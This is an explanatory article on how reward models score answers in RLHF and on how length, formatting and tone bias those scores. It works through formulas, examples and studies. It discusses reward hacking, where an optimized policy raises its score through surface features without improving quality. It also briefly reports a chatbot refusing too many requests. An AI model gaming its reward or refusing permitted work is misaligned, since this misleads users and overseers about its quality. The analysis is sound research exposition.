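# How reward models tell an acceptable answer from a preferred style

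## Reward models, acceptable answers and surface preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how highly a person would rate that answer. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train a language model, because training requires far more judgements than people can supply. The underlying reason, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so developers collect people's choices between answers and work from those.

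A reward model's score should depend on the content of the answer, but it also depends on length, layout, tone and wording, more in some reward models than in others. A language model trained to raise the score picks up the same biases, which are sometimes odd. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the goblin metaphors that spread through ChatGPT to a reward for playful style.

### From comparisons to a score

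The standard procedure has three stages. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a well-documented early example, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine generated answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered prompts that had no human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model. The language model being adjusted in this stage is called the policy.

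A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which was chosen and which was rejected. A ranking of four answers contains six such pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The labels can come from people, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists automatic checks against a known answer and the judgements of other language models as sources.

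To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one answer a function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

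Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the chosen answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the training algorithm lowers its average over all pairs. It pushes hardest on the pairs that the network currently puts in the wrong order. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing (a small instance of how comparisons leave the reward underdetermined). OpenAI had to fix the zero separately, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

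### Canberra and Sydney

This example scores three answers to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" The scores are invented, but any Bradley-Terry reward model uses the same arithmetic.

| Answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Canberra" | yes | 1.0 |
| B: a full sentence that names Canberra | yes | 1.8 |
| C: a long, well-formatted answer that names Sydney | no | 1.5 |

B scores 0.8 higher than A, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer B to A about 69% of the time. C scores 0.5 higher than A, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer C to A about 62% of the time, even though C names the wrong capital and A names the right one.

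Scoring B above A is an *arbitrary preference* between acceptable answers, since both are right and differ only in phrasing. Scoring C above A is a *surface override*, in which length and layout outweigh a false statement and put a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

A reward model can learn an arbitrary preference by accurately reproducing its training labels. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert illustrates ranking with an annotator who prefers a sentence about Paris that mentions the Eiffel Tower to the single word "Paris." Many users would agree with the annotator, but the preference is arbitrary in the sense that the question gave no reason for it.

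Surface features can override correctness even in a reward model that is sensitive to facts. Suppose the same network gave the bare word "Sydney" a score of 0.2. It would then score Canberra 0.8 higher than Sydney when each was a single word, but C would still beat A because length and layout add 1.3 to the score for Sydney. A reward model can therefore do well on pairs that match in style and fail when the wrong answer is better presented.

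The loss doesn't protect against this error because it includes the labels but no facts about Australia. If a labeler preferred A to C, the loss on that pair is 0.97, and training raises A's score and lowers C's. If a hurried labeler preferred C, the loss is 0.47, and the same training widens the error.

Malik and colleagues built one part of their benchmark around both concerns, using prompts with several correct answers ("Name a color of the rainbow" has seven). A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. The Canberra scores fail both tests because the lower-scoring right answer is 0.5 below the wrong one, and the right answers are 0.8 apart.

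Surface features can also override correctness in real reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example from FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, which scored two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short and true, while the other was longer, with bold text and an eager opening, and attributed the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the true one. This is a single example, chosen to introduce a remedy, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

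### Selecting answers and training a policy

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in the autumn example gives the higher-scoring answer a 0.504 probability of being preferred, which is close to a coin toss. How much the gap matters depends on how developers use the score.

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.0156 has the same effect as a lead of 5. With the Canberra scores, a program choosing between A and C would return Sydney every time. Given all three answers, it would return B, which is both correct and well phrased, so the surface override between A and C would go unnoticed.

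Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the usual formulation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over the answers that the policy produces. Here π is the policy's probability for an answer, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before this training began, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting point. The second term is there because the reward model saw a limited range of answers during its own training and is reliable only near them. OpenAI used the same kind of penalty for InstructGPT, to limit what it called overoptimization of the reward model.

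Overoptimization of this sort leads to *reward hacking*, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. The term does not imply that the policy intends this. Optimization selects for whatever raises the score, and adding headings to an answer is usually easier than getting a fact right.

The two failures have different effects under this pressure. An arbitrary preference for full sentences produces a policy that always writes full sentences. Its answers may become more uniform and wordier while staying true. A surface override causes harm mainly when the policy can't produce the correct answer, or does so only occasionally. A long, well-formatted answer that named Canberra would presumably outscore everything in the table, so a policy that can produce the correct answer doesn't reduce its reward by giving it. When it can't, a well-written false answer can score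 higher than a plain admission of ignorance.

### Acceptability and surface features

An answer is *acceptable* if its content is true, relevant, sufficiently complete and safe. A *surface feature* is a property of wording, length, layout or tone that can change without affecting whether the answer is acceptable.

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT also marked, yes or no, whether each answer made things up, failed to follow the instruction, broke a stated constraint or gave harmful advice. These labels came close to recording acceptability, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. The rankings didn't measure acceptability, because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user when it collected training data and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

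Surface features are easier to count. Shinoda and colleagues measured five: the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of an answer's words that repeat words from the question. Whether a feature is superficial in a given case depends on the prompt, so counting alone cannot settle it. Most of the difficult cases are of three kinds.

Length is the most common surface preference. A longer answer may contain padding, or it may contain a step that completes a proof or a warning that makes a recipe safe. Shinoda and colleagues tested a simple correction that subtracts 0.001 points for every character. On test pairs where the better answer was shorter, the accuracy of FsfairX rose from 77.93% to 85.12%. Where the better answer was longer, it fell from 95.14% to 93.45%. FsfairX gained more than it lost, but for a second reward model, GRM, the loss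 (1.80 points) slightly exceeded the gain (1.65). A length penalty applies equally to padding and useful information, and how much harm it does depends on how biased the reward model was to begin with.

When a user asks for a particular format, following it is part of giving an acceptable answer. Lambert gives the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." Ordinary capitals make an answer to this prompt worse, although they would not matter under almost any other prompt. Malik and colleagues test reward models on requests of this type, such as an instruction to avoid the letter u, and use a program to check whether answers comply. A reward model that ignored form altogether would fail these tests.

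Hedging is harder to classify because it looks like tone. "It may be Canberra, though I am not certain" adds nothing useful when the question has a settled answer. In a forecast, or an answer to a medical question on which trials conflict, similar hedging may be the most accurate part, and deleting it to sound more confident would make a true statement false. Whether a hedge is only a matter of style therefore depends on the evidence, about which both the labeler and the reward model may lack information.

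### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes three reward model designs. The way each computes its score affects how surface features influence that score.

The reward model described so far is a scalar model, which the literature also calls discriminative. Developers build it by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a single number. The model takes little compute to run and can be trained directly with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that its weakness is opacity. A score of 1.5 for the Sydney answer doesn't show how much the layout added or how much the wrong city subtracted.

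A generative reward model keeps the ability to generate text, and it writes a judgement before giving a score or a verdict. A reader can therefore check whether the judgement mentions Sydney, but nothing in the design guarantees that the score or verdict follows from the judgement. A developer can ask the model to rate a single answer or to choose the best of several.

The implicit reward model is a by-product of training a policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate scorer. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and solved it for the reward. The result is

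$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where *Z*(*x*) depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two answers to one prompt that last term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and training adjusts the policy itself. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Afterwards the policy doubles as a reward model: an answer scores high if training has made it more probable than it was before.

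Implicit reward models tend to rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than scalar ones, even when both use the same data, loss and underlying network. One suspected cause was that an implicit model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a puzzle in which checking a route through a graph is easy but finding one is hard. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the scalar model, but produced no valid routes itself.

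Razin and colleagues trace the gap to wording instead. A scalar model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which can be similar for two phrasings of the same idea. The implicit score comes from the probabilities of the particular words, so training that raises the score of "Canberra" may leave the score of the full sentence about Canberra unchanged, or even lower it. In tests with six small language models, the implicit versions did worse than the scalar ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On new subject matter (mathematics and code), they did as well or better.

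## What comparisons between answers can and cannot teach a reward model

A preference pair records which of two answers a labeler chose, but not why. More pairs rule out some possible reasons. Others fit the choices equally well however many pairs a developer collects, so a reward model can end up favouring length even when no labeler cared about it.

### What the choices determine

Comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this number can be different for each prompt. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a sentence about Canberra scores 1.8 and a sonnet scores 4.0, that doesn't make the sonnet the better answer, because no labeler compared the two. These added numbers are harmless in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning,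 where the competing answers all belong to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that they don't change the optimal policy. They do matter to a developer who discards every training example that scores below a fixed threshold.

Apart from this shift, comparisons can in principle determine the whole reward. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) restates a proof that the best-fitting reward matches the true one up to a constant if the data set is large enough and its chosen and rejected answers cover every possible answer. How often labelers disagree determines the estimated gap between two answers' rewards. If 69% of them prefer B to A, the gap is 0.8. If all of them do, we can tell only that the gap is large.

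Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore carry more information than error-free ones. Their result assumes infinite data and labelers whose mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly. Mistakes caused by fatigue or by the layout don't follow that formula.

Coverage is the other condition that fails in practice. Suppose that in every pair of a data set the correct answer is also the longer one, and that labelers choose it 75% of the time. Let an answer's score be *a* points for being correct plus *b* points for being long. The best fit requires only that *a* + *b* = 1.1, so all three of these reward models reproduce the choices equally well:

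| Points for correct (*a*) | Points for long (*b*) | Lead of a long correct answer over a short wrong one | Lead of a short correct answer over a long wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |

The three reward models differ only in the last column, which covers a kind of pair that the data set doesn't contain. The third model has a complete surface override but would still pass any test drawn from the same source as the data set. Collecting more pairs of the kinds already in the data set wouldn't help tell the models apart, but adding pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would.

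*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data from it are enough to infer a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. The shift between prompts is compatible with this definition, but the mixture of correctness and length is not, because the first reward model in the table would select the short correct answer and the third would select the long wrong one.

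Skalse and colleagues study sequential decision tasks with a finite number of states, so their theorems apply to language models only by analogy, but two of their points carry over. When a learned reward is used in situations very unlike those it was learned from, its values depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to produce some fits rather than others. They also prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity about the reward when each source resolves something the other doesn't. This is a reason to add a different kind of label to a reward model's training data, such as a correctness check, before collecting more comparisons.

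### Why a useless feature gets weight

In most real data, length and correctness are only partly correlated, so a single best fit exists. That fit can still give weight to length even when length doesn't affect anyone's choice, and a small regression shows why.

Suppose labelers respond only to an answer's quality, *C*. The reward model cannot observe *C* directly, so it must predict *C* from a weighted sum of *M*, a noisy reading of the content, and *L*, the answer's length, measured without error. The noisy reading is *M* = *C* + *e*, where the error *e* has variance *s*² and is unrelated to everything else. *C* and *L* each have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

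The least-squares weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

$$w_M(1+s^2) + w_L\,\rho = 1, \qquad w_M\,\rho + w_L = \rho$$

The second can be rewritten as *w*<sub>L</sub> = ρ(1 − *w*<sub>M</sub>), so length gets weight whenever the reading of the content gets less than full weight. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$w_M = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_L = \frac{\rho\, s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}$$

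The table below shows how the weights change with the noise when the correlation is 0.5. The last column gives the lead in length that cancels a one-point lead in the content reading.

| Noise in the content reading (*s*²) | Weight on content reading | Weight on length | Length needed to cancel one point of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 6.0 |
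| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.4 |

The less accurately a reward model measures the quality of an answer's content, the more weight it gives to surface features such as length. When the noise in that measurement is as large as the variation in quality, length gets a weight of 0.29, although it affects neither quality nor labelers' choices. More data from the same source would make the estimate of this weight more precise but would not lower it. Measuring content more accurately would lower it, as would using data in which length and quality are less correlated.

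Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because using length makes predictions more accurate on this data. With *s*² = 1, the average squared error is 0.43 when the predictor uses both length and the content reading, and 0.50 when it uses the content reading alone. If the same weights are applied to answers whose length is unrelated to their quality, the first predictor's error rises to 0.59, while the second's stays at 0.50.

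Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claims more generally that an algorithm fitted to one training distribution will use a spurious feature whenever that feature correlates with the outcome. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because length correlates with quality but gets no weight when the content reading is perfect. Correlation produces the bias only when the content reading is imperfect.

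The regression is a linear analogue of real reward model training, which fits a neural network by minimising a logistic loss over pairs of answers. The analogy is close if *C*, *M* and *L* stand for differences between two answers and follow a joint normal distribution, because the probability that a labeler chooses the first answer, given *M* and *L*, then rises with the same weighted sum. Real answers don't meet these assumptions. The noise varies from prompt to prompt, and it may grow with length, since long answers are harder to check. The figure of 0.29 therefore doesn't describe any actual reward model, but the direction of the effect should hold more widely. A network can also weigh features differently for different prompts, so it should rely most on surface features where content is hardest to judge.

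Labelers may also like length for its own sake. If their choices depended on *C* + *bL*, the weight on length would be 0.29 plus *b*, and a developer could not tell from the weight alone how much came from the labelers' taste and how much from the reward model's limited ability to assess answers.

### Forced choices and ties

Labelers often have no preference between two answers. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public data set of choices between assistant answers. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what sort of running or programme the user wants. The average gap between their scores was 0.0027 across ten reward models that other researchers had trained on this data, but the data set still marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

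An extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 allows for ties. It makes the probability of a clear preference

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + \theta\, e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

with the same formula in reverse for the other answer, and gives a tie the probability that remains. The parameter θ is at least 1 and sets how readily labelers call a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the ordinary model returns. For two answers of equal quality, the probability of a tie is one third at θ = 2 and two thirds at θ = 5.

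Liu and colleagues ask what happens when labelers really behave this way but have to pick a winner, and the developer fits the ordinary model to their picks. They assume that a labeler with no preference tosses a coin. If the true gap between two answers is Δ, the ordinary model then learns

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-\Delta}}$$

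The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the learned gap is too small. At θ = 5, a true gap of 1 is learned as 0.58 and a true gap of 3 as 2.15. The gap never shrinks by more than log((1+θ²)/2θ), which is 0.96 at θ = 5, but small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones.

If labelers break ties by coin toss, forced choice shrinks the score gap between a better and a worse answer, but with enough labels two equally good answers still get equal scores. The reward model learns a surface preference when labelers instead break ties by a visible feature such as length. Suppose that at θ = 5 they choose the longer of two tied answers 70% of the time. The longer of two equally good answers then wins 63% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.55 higher. This is almost as large as the 0.58 gap it learns from coin-toss labels when one answer's true score is 1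 higher.

Training on a recorded tie pulls the two answers' scores together, because the tie probability is highest when the scores are equal. The standard loss has no label for ties. Each recorded choice pushes the two scores apart, so they stay level only if opposite choices balance out across similar pairs.

There is little experimental support for using ties. Liu and colleagues had no human data with ties, so they used two open language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to mark ties in HH-RLHF. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama marked 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553, far fewer than θ = 5 would imply. In a separate test on the original data, which has no ties, they used θ = 5 to correct for the lost preference strength. Answers from a small language model trained with the correction beat those from one trained without it in 56% of decided comparisons when Llama was the judge, and 54% when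 Qwen was.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a related prediction, that a reward model trained on forced choices should do badly where people have no common preference. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs of answers. The researchers correlated these estimates with the predictions of a publicly available reward model. The correlation was 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. However, it was nearly the same for pairs that were paraphrases of each other (0.63) as for the rest (0.64).

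The paper's abstract reports weak correlations for both kinds of pair, but in these figures paraphrases receive almost no penalty. That fits the coin-toss account, in which labels on equivalent answers mostly cancel out, but 26 paraphrase pairs are only weak evidence either way.

### Content factors and counterfactual invariance

Researchers often describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to motivate its training method, CausalRM. The graph divides the factors in a prompt and its answer into content factors, which determine how good the answer is, and non-causal factors, such as length or a flattering tone, which do not. In a standard reward model, arrows run from both groups to the score, and the aim is to remove the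 one that starts at the non-causal factors. The regression above explains how that arrow arises even when labelers respond to content alone.

Yang and colleagues state their aim as a score that is statistically independent of the non-causal factors. Taken literally, this condition is too strict. In the first row of the regression table, the score equals true quality but still has a correlation of 0.5 with length, because better answers in that data happen to be longer. A reward model that met the condition would have to be less sensitive to quality.

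The target that fits the graph better is *counterfactual invariance*. Let *y*(*a*) and *y*(*a*′) be two versions of one answer that differ only because a writer set a surface feature to *a* or to *a*′. The score is counterfactually invariant to that feature if

$$r\big(x, y(a)\big) = r\big(x, y(a')\big)$$

for every prompt, answer and pair of values. This condition says nothing about how the feature is distributed across different answers, so good answers may still be longer on average.

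Invariance to superficial features is not enough, since a reward model that scored every answer zero would satisfy it. The score must also respond to changes in content. A developer cannot write one list of superficial features for every prompt, because which features are superficial depends on the prompt. The condition also assumes that a writer can change these features without changing the content, which is easy with bold text but difficult with length.

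### When the content factors can be recovered

If content and surface factors are mixed in the text, a method that separates them needs a guarantee that it finds the right factors. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove two such guarantees in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. In both, "recovering" the content factors means finding a representation that holds the same information as those factors and nothing else, possibly arranged differently.

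The first result applies when the developer can measure a stand-in for the spurious feature, such as word count. It assumes that the hidden factors can be reconstructed exactly from the text. It also assumes that changing the stand-in shifts the distribution of the spurious factors enough that anything depending on them has a different distribution for at least two values of the stand-in. Under these assumptions, the content factors can be recovered, whatever the causal links among the hidden factors.

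Ng and colleagues define content as the largest set of factors that are independent of the stand-in. If longer answers are more often complete, then completeness is not independent of length, and it counts as spurious. In the regression example, with its correlation of 0.5, quality itself would not count as content. The guarantee holds, but only for the part of quality that is independent of length, and a reward model built on that part could discard useful information.

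The second result needs no stand-in and relies on differences between labelers. Each labeler's judgement depends on some of the hidden factors, and the method recovers those that all labelers share. For these to be the content factors, two conditions must hold:

- every labeler's judgement depends on all of the content factors
- no spurious factor influences every labeler.

Ng and colleagues call both conditions necessary, because a spurious factor that everyone responds to would look the same in the data as a real one.

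Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. The first fails when, for example, a labeler doesn't know why leaves change colour and so can't judge whether an answer about it is true. The second doesn't hold in the most troublesome case, where all labelers lean slightly towards long or well-formatted answers, perhaps because they share instructions or time pressure. The result applies best to personal quirks, such as one labeler's dislike of exclamation marks.

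The theorem also requires more than typical preference data contain. It assumes that each labeler's judgement is a number, equal to a weighted sum of the hidden factors plus noise, but most data sets record only choices. The labelers' weightings must differ enough to span all the hidden factors, so there must be at least as many distinct weightings as factors. According to Padmakumar and colleagues, the usual practice is to collect a single judgement per pair from one annotator, which leaves little to compare between labelers. Ng and colleagues develop and test their practical method only for the case with a stand-in.

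### Reward models that fit the same data and disagree

When several reward functions fit the comparison data, the design of the reward model helps determine which one it learns. Razin and colleagues' comparison of scalar and implicit reward models shows this clearly because the two kinds differ only in how they compute the score.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that expressed agreement, which they always marked as chosen, and four that expressed disagreement. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly. The researchers then replaced the answers with paraphrases. The scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the implicit models had nearly reversed the intended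 preference on wording they had not seen.

The explanation lies in how one training step on a pair (*y*<sub>w</sub>, *y*<sub>l</sub>) changes the score of some other answer *ȳ* to a prompt *x̄*. Razin and colleagues simplify by freezing the layers that produce the network's internal representation *h*, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and answer. For a scalar model the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar{x},\bar{y}),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

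where η is the step size, *g* is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, and the angle brackets measure how well the two lists of numbers align. The new answer's score rises if its representation resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. A paraphrase of the chosen answer therefore usually gains too.

For an implicit model, the corresponding formula compares the two answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Matching tokens in similar contexts raise the new answer's score, while differing tokens can lower it, especially if they could stand in the same place. This happens because a language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one. Making "yes" more probable at the start of an answer takes probability away from "certainly", so a training step that rewards one form of agreement can penalise another.

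Razin and colleagues prove that when answers are only one token long, training an implicit model never changes the difference in score between two tokens absent from the training data, so its accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%. A scalar model can rank them correctly if its representations are well organised.

Average accuracies from the tests with six language models are more mixed. UltraFeedback contains general chat answers, and RewardMATH contains solutions to math problems.

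| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |

The RewardMATH rows support the theory well. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, and only the implicit models' accuracy collapsed when the form of the solutions changed. The chat results are harder to interpret. The implicit models were less accurate throughout, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the scalar models. Razin and colleagues argue that the held-out chat pairs differ from the training pairs mainly in wording, which would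 explain why much of the gap already appears in the first row. They also tested two other explanations, the implicit model's use of partial answers and its comparison with the starting model, and neither accounted for the difference. Why implicit models do better on unfamiliar subject matter remains open.

Scalar models can also be swayed by surface features. Their representations encode length and style along with meaning, and Yang and colleagues point out that a reward model can inherit these features from the language model it was built on. If chosen answers in the training data are usually longer, the difference *h*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *h*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>) points partly towards length. Each training step then raises the scores of other long answers, including those on subjects no labeler compared.

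## Observational studies of human choices and trained reward models

Researchers can look for preferences for surface features in users' votes, labelled preference pairs and the scores of trained reward models without altering any answers. They usually use regression, which estimates how much an answer's chance of winning or its score varies with one feature while the other measured features stay fixed.

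### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users send a prompt to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the research group that ran it, ranked the chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, estimating one strength θ for each chatbot rather than a score for each answer. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested.

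LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) addresses both by adding the length and markdown of the answers to the regression (markdown is the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists). In outline, the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> measure a style feature of the two answers, and γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. Each feature has its own γ, which is the same for all chatbots. The adjusted ranking uses the strengths alone, so it estimates which chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

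Suppose chatbot K writes the longer answer in 80% of its contests with chatbot M. K wins 57% of those contests and 43% of the rest, so it wins 54% overall and ranks above M. But the longer answer wins 57% of the time whoever wrote it, so the regression gives K and M equal strengths. The regression can separate strength from length only because K sometimes writes the shorter answer. If K's answers were always longer, and these were the only two chatbots, strength and length would explain the votes equally well.

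With the real votes, the adjustment changed the ranking, and LMSYS concluded that style has a strong effect on a chatbot's position. However, the regression adjusts for each chatbot's average quality, not the quality of each answer. If a chatbot writes more on questions it can answer well, its longer answers will also be its better ones, and the estimated effect of length will include the effect of quality.

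Refusals may cause a similar confusion. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article based on a reading of individual contests, describes GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and also notes that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short and plain, so some of the weight on length and formatting may come from votes against refusals, which are votes about content.

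A follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* from LMArena (now Arena), added emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Arena warns that this analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may be correlated with better answers.

*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, gives more direct evidence that raters put presentation ahead of accuracy. Crowd workers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers, and their ratings favoured answers with factual errors over ones that were too short or ungrammatical. Raters can see length and grammar at a glance, but they have to know or look up the facts.

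### How often the longer answer wins

A simpler statistic is the share of preference pairs in which labelers chose the longer answer. If length and choice were unrelated, the share would be 50%. A higher share may reflect a bias toward length, but labelers who don't care about length would also choose longer answers more often if those answers contained more of what they wanted.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) develop this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality of an answer into *desirability*, which covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer. They define desirability as independent of length, and measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the words are given the instruction. In their account, quality rises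 with the sum of desirability and information mass.

To test the division, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write several kinds of answer and compare each kind with its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Answers pasted three times in a row, which adds length but no information, won less than half the time, as did long answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Concise answers did worse than ordinary ones and detailed answers did better, and information mass rose with word count. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly by adding information.

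The test with unrelated detail supports this better than the test with repeated text, because a judge could penalise obvious repetition and still reward smoother padding. But conditional entropy is a weak measure of useful information, because three unrequested facts about Canberra would raise the information mass of an answer that needed only one word. The judge was also a language model. In one example from the same work, where the task was to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one.

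The division nevertheless changes how a raw length correlation should be read. Let *D*, *H* and *L* be the differences between two answers in desirability, information and length. Suppose a judge ignores length and chooses whichever answer has the higher *D* + *H*. If *D* and *H* vary equally, *D* is unrelated to the other two, and *H* and *L* have a correlation of 0.6, then

$$\text{corr}(D+H,\; L) = \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.42$$

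If the differences also follow a joint normal distribution, the judge chooses the longer answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.42)}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

Always choosing the longer answer would therefore match 64% of the choices of a judge who gives length no weight. The right baseline for a length statistic is the share that information alone would produce, and this share varies between data sets.

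Hu and colleagues controlled for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions against reference answers. Their version uses a reference answer in the same length range as the answer being tested. Training the open Tülu 2 models with DPO raised their win rates on both versions, but by less on the length-matched one. Matching lengths removes the advantage of padding, but also some of the credit for useful extra content.

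### Reward scores and labelled features

The same kind of regression can use a reward model's scores in place of human choices. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One had trained on three general data sets, and the other had trained on HH-RLHF as well. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended targets of training, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted

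$$r(x_i, y) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_\tau(x_i,y) + \varepsilon$$

where *t*<sub>τ</sub> is 1 if the answer has feature τ and 0 if it does not. The constant α<sub>i</sub> is different for every prompt, so the weights β come from differences between answers to the same prompt.

The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first reward model to 2.09 in the second, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on these choices was therefore associated with a smaller, but still positive, weight on eloquence. A weight of 0.81 is modest compared with the range of scores, which ran from −8.5 to 6.2, but a much smaller lead can decide a best-of-N selection.

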